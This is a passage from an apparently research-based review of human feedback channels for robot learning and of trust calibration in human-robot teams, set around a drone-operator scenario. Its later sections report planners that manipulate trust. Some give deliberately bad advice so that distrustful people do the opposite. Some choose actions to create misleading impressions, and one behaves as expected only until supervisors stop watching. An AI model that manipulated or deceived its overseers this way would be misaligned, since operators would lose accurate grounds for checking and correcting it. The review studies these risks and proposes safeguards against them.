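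Their alternative, COACH, treats a rating as a comment on how an action compares with what the robot usually does. Any positive rating makes the action more likely, and any negative rating makes it less likely. A trainer used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers, so these times are close to the best anyone could achieve.

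### GUIDE

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced key presses with an on-screen rating scale. The trainer hovers the mouse over the scale, higher for better behaviour and lower for worse, and the software records the position at every step. This produces a continuous stream of ratings with many possible values, and the trainer doesn't have to find a button.

The software first corrects for delay by matching each rating with what the agent (the simulated player) was doing a fixed time earlier. That interval was 2 seconds in a bowling game and 1 second in two faster games. The researchers chose these values by testing themselves, then applied them to everyone.

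The software then adds the rating to the task's own reward:

total reward = human rating + task reward

In one game, the agent searched a maze for treasure, earning 10 points for finding it and losing 1 point for every step. Before the first success, the task reward therefore did not indicate which way to go. Human ratings can provide that guidance by rewarding promising moves along the way. Because the ratings are added to the task reward, the agent still has some guidance when the ratings are poor.

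While the person is rating, a second neural network learns to predict the ratings from what the agent saw and did. After ten minutes the person leaves, and this network supplies the ratings for another ten minutes of training. It can save a lot of human time, but it also repeats any mistakes it has learned.

Fifty adults with no experience of the tasks trained agents in the three games. Agents trained with human ratings had a success rate up to 30% higher than agents using the same learning algorithm without them, and reached the same performance in half the time. These gains came in the maze game and a hide-and-seek game. Ratings helped only slightly in bowling, where the agent received a task reward after every roll.

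Before training, participants took six short cognitive tests, including tests of reflexes and of mentally rotating shapes. People with higher scores tended to train better agents (p = 0.001), and the tests of rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors. The paper misprints the correlation coefficient, so the strength of the link is unclear. Everyone had the same ten minutes, so the quantity of ratings doesn't explain the difference. A system like this one may be worse at learning the preferences of an operator with slower reflexes, even though those preferences are just as legitimate.

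### Why ratings drift

Knox and Stone suspected that as an agent improved, trainers would demand better behaviour for the same rating. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog's moves were fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round it took the same acceptable but slow route for every group, and people rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

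| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating of the same step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The same step earned praise from people who had seen worse and criticism from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = value of this action − average value of the robot's current behaviour

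For the drone operator with w = 0.8, the fast route scores −2.6 and the slow route −1.4. Suppose a third route, along the edge of the woods, scores −2. If the drone usually crosses open ground, the new route has an advantage of +0.6 and the operator approves. If the drone has already learned to use the valley, the advantage is −0.6 and the operator disapproves. The operator's preferences are the same in both cases, but a network that learns to predict ratings receives contradictory examples and may settle on a prediction near zero.

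The advantage doesn't fully explain the results. A dog that kept behaving acceptably had an advantage of about zero because its behavior hadn't changed, yet people gave it −18.3. They may have expected it to improve after two rounds of training and marked it down when it didn't.

Drift also affects how often people give ratings. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on. They may have been tired, or may have seen less need to praise behaviour they had come to expect. A system that treats fewer positive ratings as lower approval would start to unlearn what it was doing right.

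### Pref-GUIDE

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) looked for drift in the recordings of GUIDE's 50 participants. The same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical moments that were far apart in the session. The recordings can't show whether this was drift, inattention or random error. The virtual dog experiment is stronger evidence of drift because it controlled what people had seen.

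Their remedy is to compare ratings only with others given at almost the same time. The software takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares each with every other, making 45 pairs. In each pair, the moment with the higher rating wins, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, which counts as a tie.

On GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1, two ratings tie if they differ by less than 0.1. Suppose someone rates three moments 0.20, 0.50 and 0.55. The second and third both beat the first and tie with each other. If the person's standards then rise and all three ratings fall by 0.5, the comparisons stay the same. The software trains a reward model on these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, and this model replaces GUIDE's rating predictor after the person leaves.

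The voting version combines the reward models of several people. Each of the 50 models scores both moments in a pair, which produces a vote for one of them or a tie. If 30 models vote for A, 10 vote for B and 10 tie, A gets (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7 of the vote, since a tie counts as half a vote for each moment. A final reward model learns from these shares, so a narrow majority counts for less than a unanimous vote.

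Ji and Chen tested both versions in the same three games. After the human phase, agents trained alone for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other two.

- In bowling, the version based on one person's ratings beat GUIDE when the raters were the 15 people with the highest cognitive scores. Voting did best.
- In the treasure game, it also beat GUIDE with those 15 raters, but fell slightly below GUIDE with all 50. Voting did best with either group, and even beat a detailed reward function that experts had written for the game.
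- In hide-and-seek, it again beat GUIDE with the top 15 raters. Voting did best here too and also beat the experts' reward function.

The failure in the treasure game suggests that converting ratings into comparisons corrects for shifting standards but not for a careless or confused rater. Voting reduces the effect of such raters because different people's mistakes partly cancel out. It worked here because everyone had the same goal, to find the treasure or catch the opponent. If operators had different preferences, a vote would treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Also, few teams could supply 50 raters.

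The five-second window may also suit these games better than a real mission. A round of the treasure game lasts at most 15 seconds, so a good and a bad move can easily occur within five seconds of each other. A drone crossing a field may do the same thing for five minutes, so a five-second window would contain nothing to compare.

### Ten ratings are still ten ratings

The 45 comparisons derived from ten ratings carry less information than 45 separate judgements. If A is rated clearly above B, and B clearly above C, A must be above C, so the third comparison adds no information. Ranking ten moments from best to worst conveys at most about 22 bits, while 45 separate answers could convey up to 45.

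The errors are also linked. If the person's hand slips during one rating, the slip may spoil the nine of the 45 comparisons that use that rating. If each comparison were a separate question, one slip would affect only one answer. The ten ratings are not really independent either, because the software reads the mouse position twice a second and nobody forms a new opinion that often. If the person looks away for five seconds, all ten readings may record one old opinion.

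The published algorithm then moves the window forward by one rating, so most pairs appear again in the next window. Ten minutes of rating produces 1,200 readings, which become about 53,600 comparisons, only 10,755 of them distinct. Predictive Preference Learning has a similar problem when it copies one correction to several forecast states.

The repetition matters most if the software uses the comparisons to calculate how certain its estimates are. In the earlier drone example, one choice of the valley raised the probability of w = 0.8 from 0.33 to 0.51. Counting that choice nine times would raise it to 0.98. Pref-GUIDE doesn't calculate these probabilities, so it avoids this mistake. Its benefit comes from removing the effect of drift. A designer should still count the original ratings, rather than the comparisons, when estimating how much a person has taught the system.

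### What each channel provides

People can also rate a clip after it ends instead of giving feedback during the action. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents a method for using ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and participants reported a low workload when giving them. A three-point rating can carry up to 1.6 bits. It can also show that two behaviours are both bad, which a comparison between them cannot. Raters' standards still drift, so the method allows the categories to change. It can distinguish several grades of poor behaviour early on and merge them once the robot improves.

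*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) timed eight people as they taught a robot arm three tasks by demonstration. Moving the arm by hand took 17 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the task, while using a joystick took 26 to 65 seconds and hand gestures took 38 to 75. When the robot replayed the demonstrations, it succeeded between 49% and 99% of the time. Remote operators usually can't move the machine by hand, so the joystick times are the most relevant to them.

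| Channel | Information | Time | Delay | Attention required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | At most 1 bit, or 0.45 with 12.8% errors | About 44 s per pair of videos in the paralysis study | Little effect, because the behaviour is over | Full attention to two behaviours |
| Rating of a finished clip | At most 1.6 bits on a three-point scale | Length of one clip plus a moment to answer | Little effect | Full attention to one behaviour |
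| Live rating | Up to two readings a second, which largely repeat each other | As long as the person keeps watching | 0.2–0.8 s for key presses, 1–2 s for hovering | Continuous |
| Takeover | The rejected action and its replacement | As long as the correction lasts | Varies, often by more than a third of a second | Continuous watching, then full control |
| Demonstration | A whole path, but not the alternatives the person rejected | 26–65 s by joystick for short arm tasks | None | Full control |
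| Spoken or typed description | Several preferences and when they apply | About 6 min for 73 words, including watching the task | Several seconds to process each remark | Full attention to one behaviour, then speaking |

The times come from different tasks and people, so small differences between rows mean little, but the table still shows why the number of inputs is a poor measure of usable feedback. Hovering produces the most data per minute and description the least, yet a description can state an exception that hours of hovering might never reveal.

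### Rating a robot while doing another job

The people who trained agents with TAMER, COACH and GUIDE only had to watch and rate one agent. The feedback figures from these studies are therefore upper bounds for an operator who also has a mission to run.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the supply of feedback falls. In virtual reality, 48 people sorted crates that a humanoid robot brought them. As a side task, they gave a thumbs up or thumbs down for whether the robot kept enough distance from people and other robots. One group could rate the robot whenever they liked, while the other received a prompt after every third crate.

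| | Ratings started by the person | Ratings on request |
|---|---|---|
| Average number in a session of up to 15 minutes | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share that were positive | 78% | 93% |
| Most information per rating | 0.76 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Most information per session | 4.0 bits | 3.4 bits |

The last two rows follow from the share of positive ratings, because an answer that is nearly always the same is predictable and so carries little information. By this measure, the people who gave fewer ratings provided at least as much information as those who rated on request. Their ratings also matched how safe they later said they had felt, while the ratings given on request matched much less well. The two groups reported similar workloads.

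Prompts may work better under other conditions. These prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which might have put people in a good mood. A safety stop also prevented any collision, so the distance was always literally "sufficient". A prompt right after a near miss might have produced more useful answers.

Four of the 48 people gave no ratings and are excluded from the averages. With GUIDE's interface, 15 minutes would have produced 1,800 readings. Sorting crates is calmer than directing drones under threat, and the participants worked at the research institute that ran the study. The effect of rating on people's main work is poorly understood. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 earlier studies and list only two that measured performance on the main task.

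### A feedback budget for a one-hour mission

Suppose an operator directs several drones for an hour, with 10 minutes of flight out, 40 minutes of searching and 10 minutes of flight back. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- The operator can answer questions only on the way out, and spends just over two minutes on them. Each comparison takes 44 seconds, as in the paralysis study.
- During the search, the system asks nothing. The operator volunteers ratings half as often as the people sorting crates, because the work is harder, and each takes 3 seconds.
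- The operator takes over four times for the sake of the mission, so these corrections cost no extra teaching time.
- On the way back, the operator describes what went well or badly in about 75 words. Speaking takes 30 seconds, and checking the system's interpretation takes another 30.

| Feedback | Amount | Extra time | Most information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 3 | 2 min 12 s | 1.3 bits |
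| Voluntary ratings | 7 | 21 s | 5.3 bits |
| Takeovers | 4 | None | 4 rejected actions and their replacements |
| Spoken description | 1 | 1 min | A few preferences with their conditions |

In total, the operator gives 14 judgements and one short description, which take about three and a half minutes. That is 6% of the hour, or a little more than half the attention one drone needed in the earlier fan-out example.

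The 6.6 bits from comparisons and ratings could in theory single out one of about 100 possible sets of reward weights. In practice they would distinguish far fewer, because answers overlap and many questions are uninformative. The original question about the drone's two routes yielded only 0.15 bits. If operators make errors as often as Kompatscher and colleagues' participants did, there is also about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the three comparisons is wrong. This much feedback could therefore adjust two or three weights that were already roughly right, but it could not train a neural network from scratch, which took Christiano and colleagues 700 comparisons.

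The assumptions about the operator's time matter more than the exact speeds. An operator who is busy on the flight out has no time for comparisons, and one who is busy for the whole mission gives feedback only by taking over. A four-minute questionnaire before take-off would cover more situations than three comparisons and give the system a better starting point.

Over ten such missions, the system would collect 30 comparisons, 70 ratings and 40 takeovers. It could combine the comparisons directly if the operator's preferences stayed the same, but it could not combine the ratings this way, because a thumbs up on the first day may reflect a lower standard than one on the tenth.

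## Does adapting to the operator lead to well-placed trust?

A drone that has learned to fly down the valley will please a cautious operator more than one that keeps crossing open ground, but it won't be any better at detecting gunmen. If the operator trusts it more because it follows their priorities, and then stops checking its threat estimates, adaptation may have made the mission more dangerous. To find out, researchers have to measure trust, reliance, and trust calibration, which is how well the operator's trust matches what the drone can do. The main experiments on adaptation measured trust and reliance but not calibration.

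### How trust rises and falls

In the threat-search task, the software that advises the soldier keeps a running estimate of the soldier's trust. Bhat and Shi represent trust as a number t between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Good experiences add to α and bad ones to β, and the average of the curve is

trust = α / (α + β)

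Each person has their own starting values and their own step sizes for a success and a failure. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a similar mission with α starting at 100 and β at 50, which gives a starting trust of 0.67. From there, a success adds 10 to α and raises trust to 0.69, while a failure adds 20 to β and lowers trust to 0.59. After that failure, the robot needs four successes to bring trust back to 0.67. As α and β grow, each new event changes trust less.

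People seem to react more strongly to failures than to successes. In construction-style tasks, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that trust rose quickly after a success and dropped sharply after a failure. The share of participants willing to try the robot again fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two. Optimistic participants were not bothered by a single error, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct it.

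In Bhat and Shi's model, a recommendation succeeds if it turns out at least as well as the alternative would have, according to the person's own weights, so good advice can count as a failure. Suppose the drone reports a 30% chance of a gunman, and the soldier puts a weight of 0.9 on health and 0.1 on time. If an injury and a delay each carry a penalty of 10 before weighting, sending the armoured robot first has a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1, while walking straight in has an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7. The software should recommend the armoured robot. But seven times out of ten there is no gunman, so the recommendation counts as a failure because it only delayed the soldier, and trust falls.

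Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, saw this effect in simulations. When the simulated person and the robot were both extremely risk-averse, trust was generally low even though their weights matched, because the robot planned for the average outcome while the person judged the actual one.

### What an accepted recommendation shows

In the model, people accept a recommendation outright with probability t. If q is the chance that they would have chosen the same action unaided, then

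P(accept) = t + (1 − t)q

P(reject) = (1 − t)(1 − q)

The software uses these probabilities to update its estimate of the person's weights by Bayes' rule, as it would with answers to comparisons. For a drone that recommends the valley, the table shows how much weaker the evidence from an acceptance becomes as trust rises. These values are calculated from the formulas and are not experimental results. With no trust, the probabilities are the same as when the operator simply chooses between the two routes.

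| Trust | Chance of accepting if w = 0.2 | Chance of accepting if w = 0.8 | Acceptance favours w = 0.8 by a factor of | Rejection favours w = 0.2 by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 3.3 |

A rejection is equally strong evidence at every level of trust, because it only happens when the operator decides for themselves. But rejections become rarer as trust rises. An operator with w = 0.2 rejects the valley 61% of the time when t = 0.2, but only 8% of the time when t = 0.9. At t = 0.9, it takes about 21 acceptances to cancel out one rejection.

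The software can badly misjudge an operator's preferences if it underestimates trust. Suppose it assumes t = 0.2 when trust is really 0.9, and the operator accepts the valley ten times in a row. Starting from equal probabilities, the software will calculate odds of about 1,800 to 1 that the operator is cautious. The correct odds are 1.8 to 1, because at t = 0.9 even an operator with w = 0.2 would accept all ten recommendations 45% of the time. The software would then recommend the valley even more consistently, and a trusting operator would probably keep accepting it.

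The system can avoid mistaking deference for preference by asking what the operator wants before it shows a recommendation. For a trusting operator, the few comparisons that can be made this way during a mission are therefore better evidence of preferences than a long record of accepted advice.

### Two experiments on adaptation

Bhat and Shi tested three versions of the recommender:

- The non-learner assumed that the person had the same weights as the robot.
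- The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but based its recommendations on its own fixed weights.
- The adaptive learner estimated the person's weights and adopted them as its own.

Each participant completed one 40-site mission with each version, in varying order. The two experiments differed in the prior. In the first, with 30 people, the software began with an informed prior, which the researchers had produced by running the learning algorithm on data from earlier participants. This prior leaned towards saving health. In the second, with 24 people, the software began with a uniform prior that treated every weight as equally likely.

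| Measure | Informed prior, non-learner | Informed prior, adaptive | Uniform prior, non-learner | Uniform prior, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations accepted (of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (7-point scale) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 37 | 39 | 38 | 31 |
| Team performance (out of 100) | 61 | 56 | 46 | 52 |

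With the informed prior, adaptation had no significant effect on trust, workload or performance. Its only significant effect was to make people intend to rely on the adaptive version less than on the non-learner. With the uniform prior, adaptation improved every measure in the table except performance, where the difference was not significant. The non-adaptive learner had trust scores similar to the non-learner's in both experiments (0.71 and 0.45), so learning someone's preferences without acting on them did little for trust.

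University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024) says that trust and team performance improve when a robot adapts. The experiments support the claim about trust only with the uniform prior, and they don't support the claim about performance. With the informed prior, the adaptive version had the lowest average performance, though that difference could be due to chance.

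The workload score also needs careful interpretation because it includes participants' opinion of their own performance. They thought they did better with the adaptive version than with either of the others, which accounts for part of the improvement in the score, but the mission results didn't confirm that they had. Participants were less frustrated too, which is a real benefit.

### What the adaptive robot was compared with

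The benefit of adapting depends on how poorly the robot's fixed weights matched participants' preferences. Bhat and Shi give no values for these weights in either experiment. In the first, they say the robot was already closely aligned with participants, so the fixed weights presumably came from the informed prior. For the second, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) say in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, a report on 12 participants, that the uniform prior also set the fixed weights. The mean of that prior is 0.5, which the 2024 simulations also used.

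Equal weights sound neutral, but in this task they favour risk. With costs of 10 for an injury and 10 for a delay, as in the simulations, the armoured robot is worth sending when

w × 10 × chance of a gunman > (1 − w) × 10

A robot with w = 0.8 would recommend protection whenever the chance of a gunman is above 25%. With w = 0.5, the chance would have to exceed 100%, so a robot considering one site at a time would always recommend sending the soldier in unprotected. The fixed robot in the experiment was probably less extreme, since gunmen were present at 23 of the 40 sites and people still accepted 28 of its recommendations. Even so, it apparently gave less weight to the soldier's health than most participants did.

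The rise in trust from 0.42 to 0.65 shows that adapting is better than keeping a poor default. A non-learner with a good default, the informed prior, did at least as well, with an average trust of 0.73. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments, but it suggests that an organisation with data from similar operators should first use that data to choose better starting weights. Adaptation should matter more for operators who differ from each other more than these students did.

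In the 2024 simulations, the effect of mismatched weights on trust also depended on how dangerous the mission was. They damaged trust when the chance of a gunman at each site was 70% but made much less difference when it was 30%, because a reckless recommendation usually turns out fine if most sites are empty.

### Did people rely on it more?

With the uniform prior, people accepted about seven more recommendations from the adaptive version than from the non-learner. Bhat and colleagues suggest that this happened because the adaptive version learned to recommend what participants were going to do anyway, rather than because participants relied on it more. The drone's threat report usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted in much the same way whatever the software recommended.

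The acceptance formula cannot show whether people accepted more of the adaptive version's recommendations because they relied on it more or because it agreed with them more often. If average trust was 0.42 and people accepted 70% of the non-learner's recommendations, the formula implies that they would have chosen the same action unaided 49% of the time. For the adaptive version, trust of 0.65 and an acceptance rate of 89% give 69%. Acceptance would then have risen because both trust and agreement increased. But the acceptance rates would be the same if people ignored the recommendations completely and their own choices matched them 70% and 89% of the time.

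An experiment could separate these explanations by having people record a choice before they see the recommendation. It would count as reliance if someone planned to walk in but sent the armoured robot on the software's advice, but not if they had planned to send the robot all along. If the advice matched what people had already decided, it could not have improved their decisions, which would also explain why performance hardly changed.

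### Why higher trust is not better calibration

People can trust a machine too much and rely on it when they shouldn't, which human-factors researchers call misuse, or trust it too little and fail to rely on it when they should, which they call disuse. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) stresses that calibration relates trust to what a system can do under the conditions its users meet, so a high average trust rating doesn't show that trust is well calibrated.

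In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a simulated robot that succeeded at only 33% of its tasks received the highest average trust of any scenario, 73. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between trust and performance, was 33. When the workload was heavy but the robot was reliable, average trust was lower, at 61, and the error was only 9. These results follow from the rules the researchers gave their simulated people, so they show that trust can be high when calibration is poor, but not how often this happens in real teams.

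To give good recommendations, a system has to estimate the facts (is there a gunman?) and know the operator's preferences (how much delay is acceptable to avoid an injury?). Learning preferences improves only its knowledge of what the operator wants. Some of the extra trust in the adaptive version in Bhat and Shi's second experiment was probably deserved, because its advice suited people better. But it relied on the same kind of threat report as the other versions, so if people also came to believe its threat reports more readily, that part of the increase in trust was misplaced.

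The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the researchers asked for a single rating of trust in the recommendations and didn't vary the accuracy of the threat reports. Separate questions about the system's knowledge of the operator's preferences and its threat estimates would have helped, because an operator might trust the first but still check the second at night.

### What a calibration test would measure

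The usual test, according to Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, is to change how trustworthy a system is and see whether people's reliance changes with it. For an adaptive drone, researchers would have to vary two things independently: whether the drone adapts to the operator, and how accurate its threat reports are. Suppose the reports are correct 90% of the time by day and 60% at night, and the test produces these invented results:

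| Version | Recommendations accepted by day | Recommendations accepted at night |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 75% | 50% |
| Adaptive | 92% | 90% |

People would trust the adaptive version more, but their trust would be less well calibrated because they would hardly notice that its reports had become worse. If acceptance instead fell from 92% to 65%, adaptation would have raised trust without hiding the drone's weakness.

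A test should also count the two kinds of error separately. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did this with people who answered questions alongside a computer. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from its help, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases where it could have. An average of the two rates would have hidden which problem was more common. The two errors also have very different consequences for a soldier, since ignoring a correct "all clear" wastes 15 seconds and believing a false one can lead to an injury.

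Misuse is hard to measure in a short experiment. If the drone is right at 90% of sites, a 40-site mission contains only four errors, and the operator may spot some of them without help. Researchers would need to run many missions or make the drone err on purpose, which is safer in a simulator. Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, recommends simulations and exercises to build trust in the Air Force's drone wingmen. To improve calibration as well, those exercises would have to include failures so that operators can learn when to check the drone.

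Subtracting a trust rating from a success rate is also a mistake unless we know what the rating means. In Guo and colleagues' model, failures count twice as much as successes, so trust in a robot that succeeds 80% of the time eventually settles at 0.67. The gap between 0.67 and 0.8 isn't evidence of disuse, because a person may rate their trust at 67 out of 100 and still follow the robot exactly when they should. Changes in reliance between good and bad conditions are more informative than the difference between the rating and the success rate.

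Benk and Sokol object that calibration makes sense only if there is a fixed standard for deciding whether advice is correct. When people are still working out what they want, a system may change their preferences, and with them the standard they use to judge it. After a month of flying down the valley, an operator with w = 0.5 may come to see crossing open ground as reckless. The drone's recommendations would then seem better than they did at first, even though the drone hasn't improved.

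The objection is strong for preferences but weaker for facts. Whether a gunman is in the building is a factual question, so researchers can test whether operators' trust follows the accuracy of threat reports. To detect a change in preferences, they could ask operators to make the same comparisons before first using the system and again some weeks later. Ideally, they would also test operators whose drone doesn't adapt. Researchers would still have to interpret any change, because operators also learn from experience and may have good reasons for becoming more cautious.

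### When adaptation makes a system less predictable

In the first experiment, people were less willing to rely on the adaptive version, which Bhat and Shi did not expect. They think the robot already had nearly the right weights, so its small adjustments brought little benefit and may have looked like inconsistency. This fits the results, but they didn't measure predictability.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. In a three-person pilot of *StretchBot* (2026), a robot that guides people through exercises, participants rated trust at 3.3 with a fixed script and 2.7 with adaptive guidance. Some measures of predictability also don't capture whether people expected what the robot did. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) calculates predictability from the smoothness of a robot's movements, but a drone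 can fly smoothly along a route that nobody expected.

Operators need predictability because they are learning too. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a guide robot repeatedly. They learned, for example, that when the robot backed up and pivoted, it was searching for a path and wasn't stuck. Their early behaviour didn't always match their later preferences. A robot that adapted quickly in the first week could have adapted to habits its user was about to drop, and made its own behaviour harder to learn.

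Behaving predictably can require a robot to follow a much worse plan, though. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, consider a robot whose best plan differs from the one its supervisor expects, because the supervisor misunderstands the task. The robot can follow the expected plan at a higher cost, follow its own plan and alarm the supervisor, or explain the difference. They treat an explanation as an action with its own cost, and look for the least information that would convince the supervisor that the robot's plan is best.

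They recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot over ten rounds. Each round, participants either watched the robot and could stop it, or earned extra points by labelling images. They saw a different map from the one the robot used, so its most efficient route looked wrong to them. Four groups worked with different robots:

- One always took the route people expected. People came to trust it, but the total cost of its movements and of the time people spent watching it averaged 3,170.
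- One always took its own best route. In the last round, trust in it averaged only 0.39, even though its routes were correct.
- One chose between the two at random, and trust averaged 0.55.
- A trust-aware robot took the expected route while trust was low and its own best route once trust was high. Trust reached 0.74, and the total cost averaged 156.

The second robot moved most efficiently but was trusted least, a clear case of disuse. People trusted a robot based on whether it did what they expected, not on how good its route was. The trust-aware robot avoided disuse by behaving as expected until people were less likely to watch, which was harmless here because its map was right. The researchers also excluded anyone who had watched three or fewer rounds, the people most likely to show the effects of too much trust.

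None of these robots explained its behaviour during the experiment. A drone that has changed its behaviour could give a short explanation, such as "I'm taking the valley because you turned away from open ground on the last two flights". This makes the change easier to predict and lets the operator correct a wrong inference, for instance by replying that there was a gun position that day. The explanation should also make clear whether the estimated preference or the facts have changed. "Fog has reduced the exposure on the fast route" gives the operator something to check, whereas "adjusted to your preferences" mostly invites them to accept the change. Each message takes attention, so it makes sense to explain route changes but not small speed adjustments.

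### Learning trust from few labels

Bhat and Shi's participants gave 40 trust ratings per mission, which a real operator could not do. In *Synthesized Trust Learning from Limited Human Feedback for Human-Load-Reduced Multi-Robot Deployments*, Pang, Huang and Liu (2021) tried to predict trust from far fewer answers. Ten volunteers watched six simulated drones search a city for victims. The volunteers rated individual flights on a five-step trust scale and said which of two flights they trusted more.

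A neural network learned to predict first the ratings and then the comparisons, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier learning. The software chose some of the flights to be rated, picking those that differed most from earlier flights and whose ratings it predicted with the least confidence. With 60 labelled flights, 20 of them chosen this way, the network predicted the rating correctly 80% of the time, which was better than with 60 flights drawn at random.

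The network represented each flight by its average speed, its formation and how much the drones' headings varied, so it learned which flights looked trustworthy to people who had nothing at stake. This is very close to learning which flights they preferred, and the comparison questions were almost the same as those used to learn rewards. However, a formation that looks untidy may still be the best way to search a ruined street.

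People's behaviour can provide evidence about their trust without any ratings. *When To Seek Help* (2024) estimated trust in an object-collecting robot only from what its human supervisors did, and the estimates followed the same pattern as the supervisors' own ratings. Most participants were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, particularly on complex tasks.

But the same intervention can also be evidence about preferences. If the operator takes over as the drone approaches open ground, they may doubt its threat estimate or dislike exposure. If the software wrongly attributes the takeover to low trust, it may try to reassure the operator instead of changing the route. If it wrongly attributes the takeover to w, it may change the route when better evidence would have satisfied the operator. A single takeover can't show which explanation is right, but the pattern over several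 missions might. A preference should show up whenever a route involves exposure, while a loss of trust is more likely to follow an error and to affect unrelated decisions, such as whether the operator accepts the drone's battery estimate.

### When a planner seeks trust

A system that can estimate trust can also plan to change it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen et al., 2018) describes a robot that infers trust from a person's actions and influences it to increase the team's long-term reward. In the experiment, a robot arm moved easy objects first and tried harder ones only once trust was high. This is sensible if the robot can handle the harder objects. But success with easy objects is little evidence that it can, so the person may trust the robot with harder ones before they have good reason to.

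The risk is greater if the planner receives a reward for trust itself. In the earlier example of thick fog, the fast route scores −1 and the valley −1.4 for an operator with w = 0.8. This time the operator doesn't know about the fog and expects the valley. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever the drone does something that raises trust, and giving an explanation lowers the score by 0.2.

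| Action | Mission reward | Cost of explaining | Trust bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly down the valley | −1.4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Take the fast route without explaining | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Take the fast route and explain the fog | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

If the drone can't explain itself, the bonus makes it choose the worse route, which the operator will like. If it can, the best action is to take the better route and mention the fog. This result depends on the size of the bonus and on the explanation working, but it shows why a system should be able to explain a decision before anyone rewards it for being trusted.

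In a driving experiment, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) tested three ways for an automated car to handle a merge with a human driver. The version that maximised trust, an example of pleasing behaviour, received a median trust rating of 5, but people also learned that it would yield and increasingly took advantage of it. A version that only tried to influence the driver received a 2. One that balanced the two aims received a 3 and was as effective at getting people to give way as the influence-only version, though it somewhat reduced their comfort.

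A planner can also benefit from distrust. In Guo and colleagues' simulations, a robot advised a person on whether to wear protective gear at 15 sites. Some planners assumed "reverse psychology", meaning that a person with low trust does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Without a reward for trust, these planners gave bad advice when trust was low so that the person would do the opposite and act correctly. The bad advice lowered trust further, which made the person more likely to do the opposite next time.

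Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, describe a related way that robots could manipulate people. People often assume that a robot's actions are the best ones for its goal and infer the goal from them. A robot that accounts for this can choose actions for the impression they create. The results were partly encouraging, since such robots could communicate more through their actions and get people more involved. But a drone could use the same ability to exaggerate a detour so that the operator believes it is more cautious than it is.

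### Proposed remedies

Guo and colleagues propose a temporary bonus for gaining trust. In their simulation, its weight fell from about 30 at the first site to 0.04 at the last, so the robot built up trust early and then concentrated on the mission. With initial trust of 0.67, the bonus hardly affected the mission score (−801 with it, −798 without). With initial trust of 0.33, it lowered the score from −768 to −833 if people did the opposite of what the robot said, but improved it from −809 to −763 if they used their own judgement, because giving such people bad advice did not help the mission.

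This bonus is safer than the one in the fog example because it depends on accuracy. The robot earned it when its advice matched what was at the site, for instance when it recommended protective gear and there was a threat. In Bhat and Shi's model, trust rises when advice suits the person's weights, so the same bonus would partly reward agreeing with the person. A designer who wants to adapt to preferences and reward trust should therefore base the reward on how accurate the system's advice is.

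A simpler remedy is to leave trust out of the reward. In the 2023 report, Bhat and colleagues argue that no trust bonus is necessary if the robot shares the person's weights and distrustful people fall back on their own judgement instead of doing the opposite. The robot then gains nothing from giving bad advice. However, the planner still takes into account that people accept more advice when they trust the robot, so it could give agreeable advice now to gain acceptance later. The argument also fails if the robot has learned the wrong weights.

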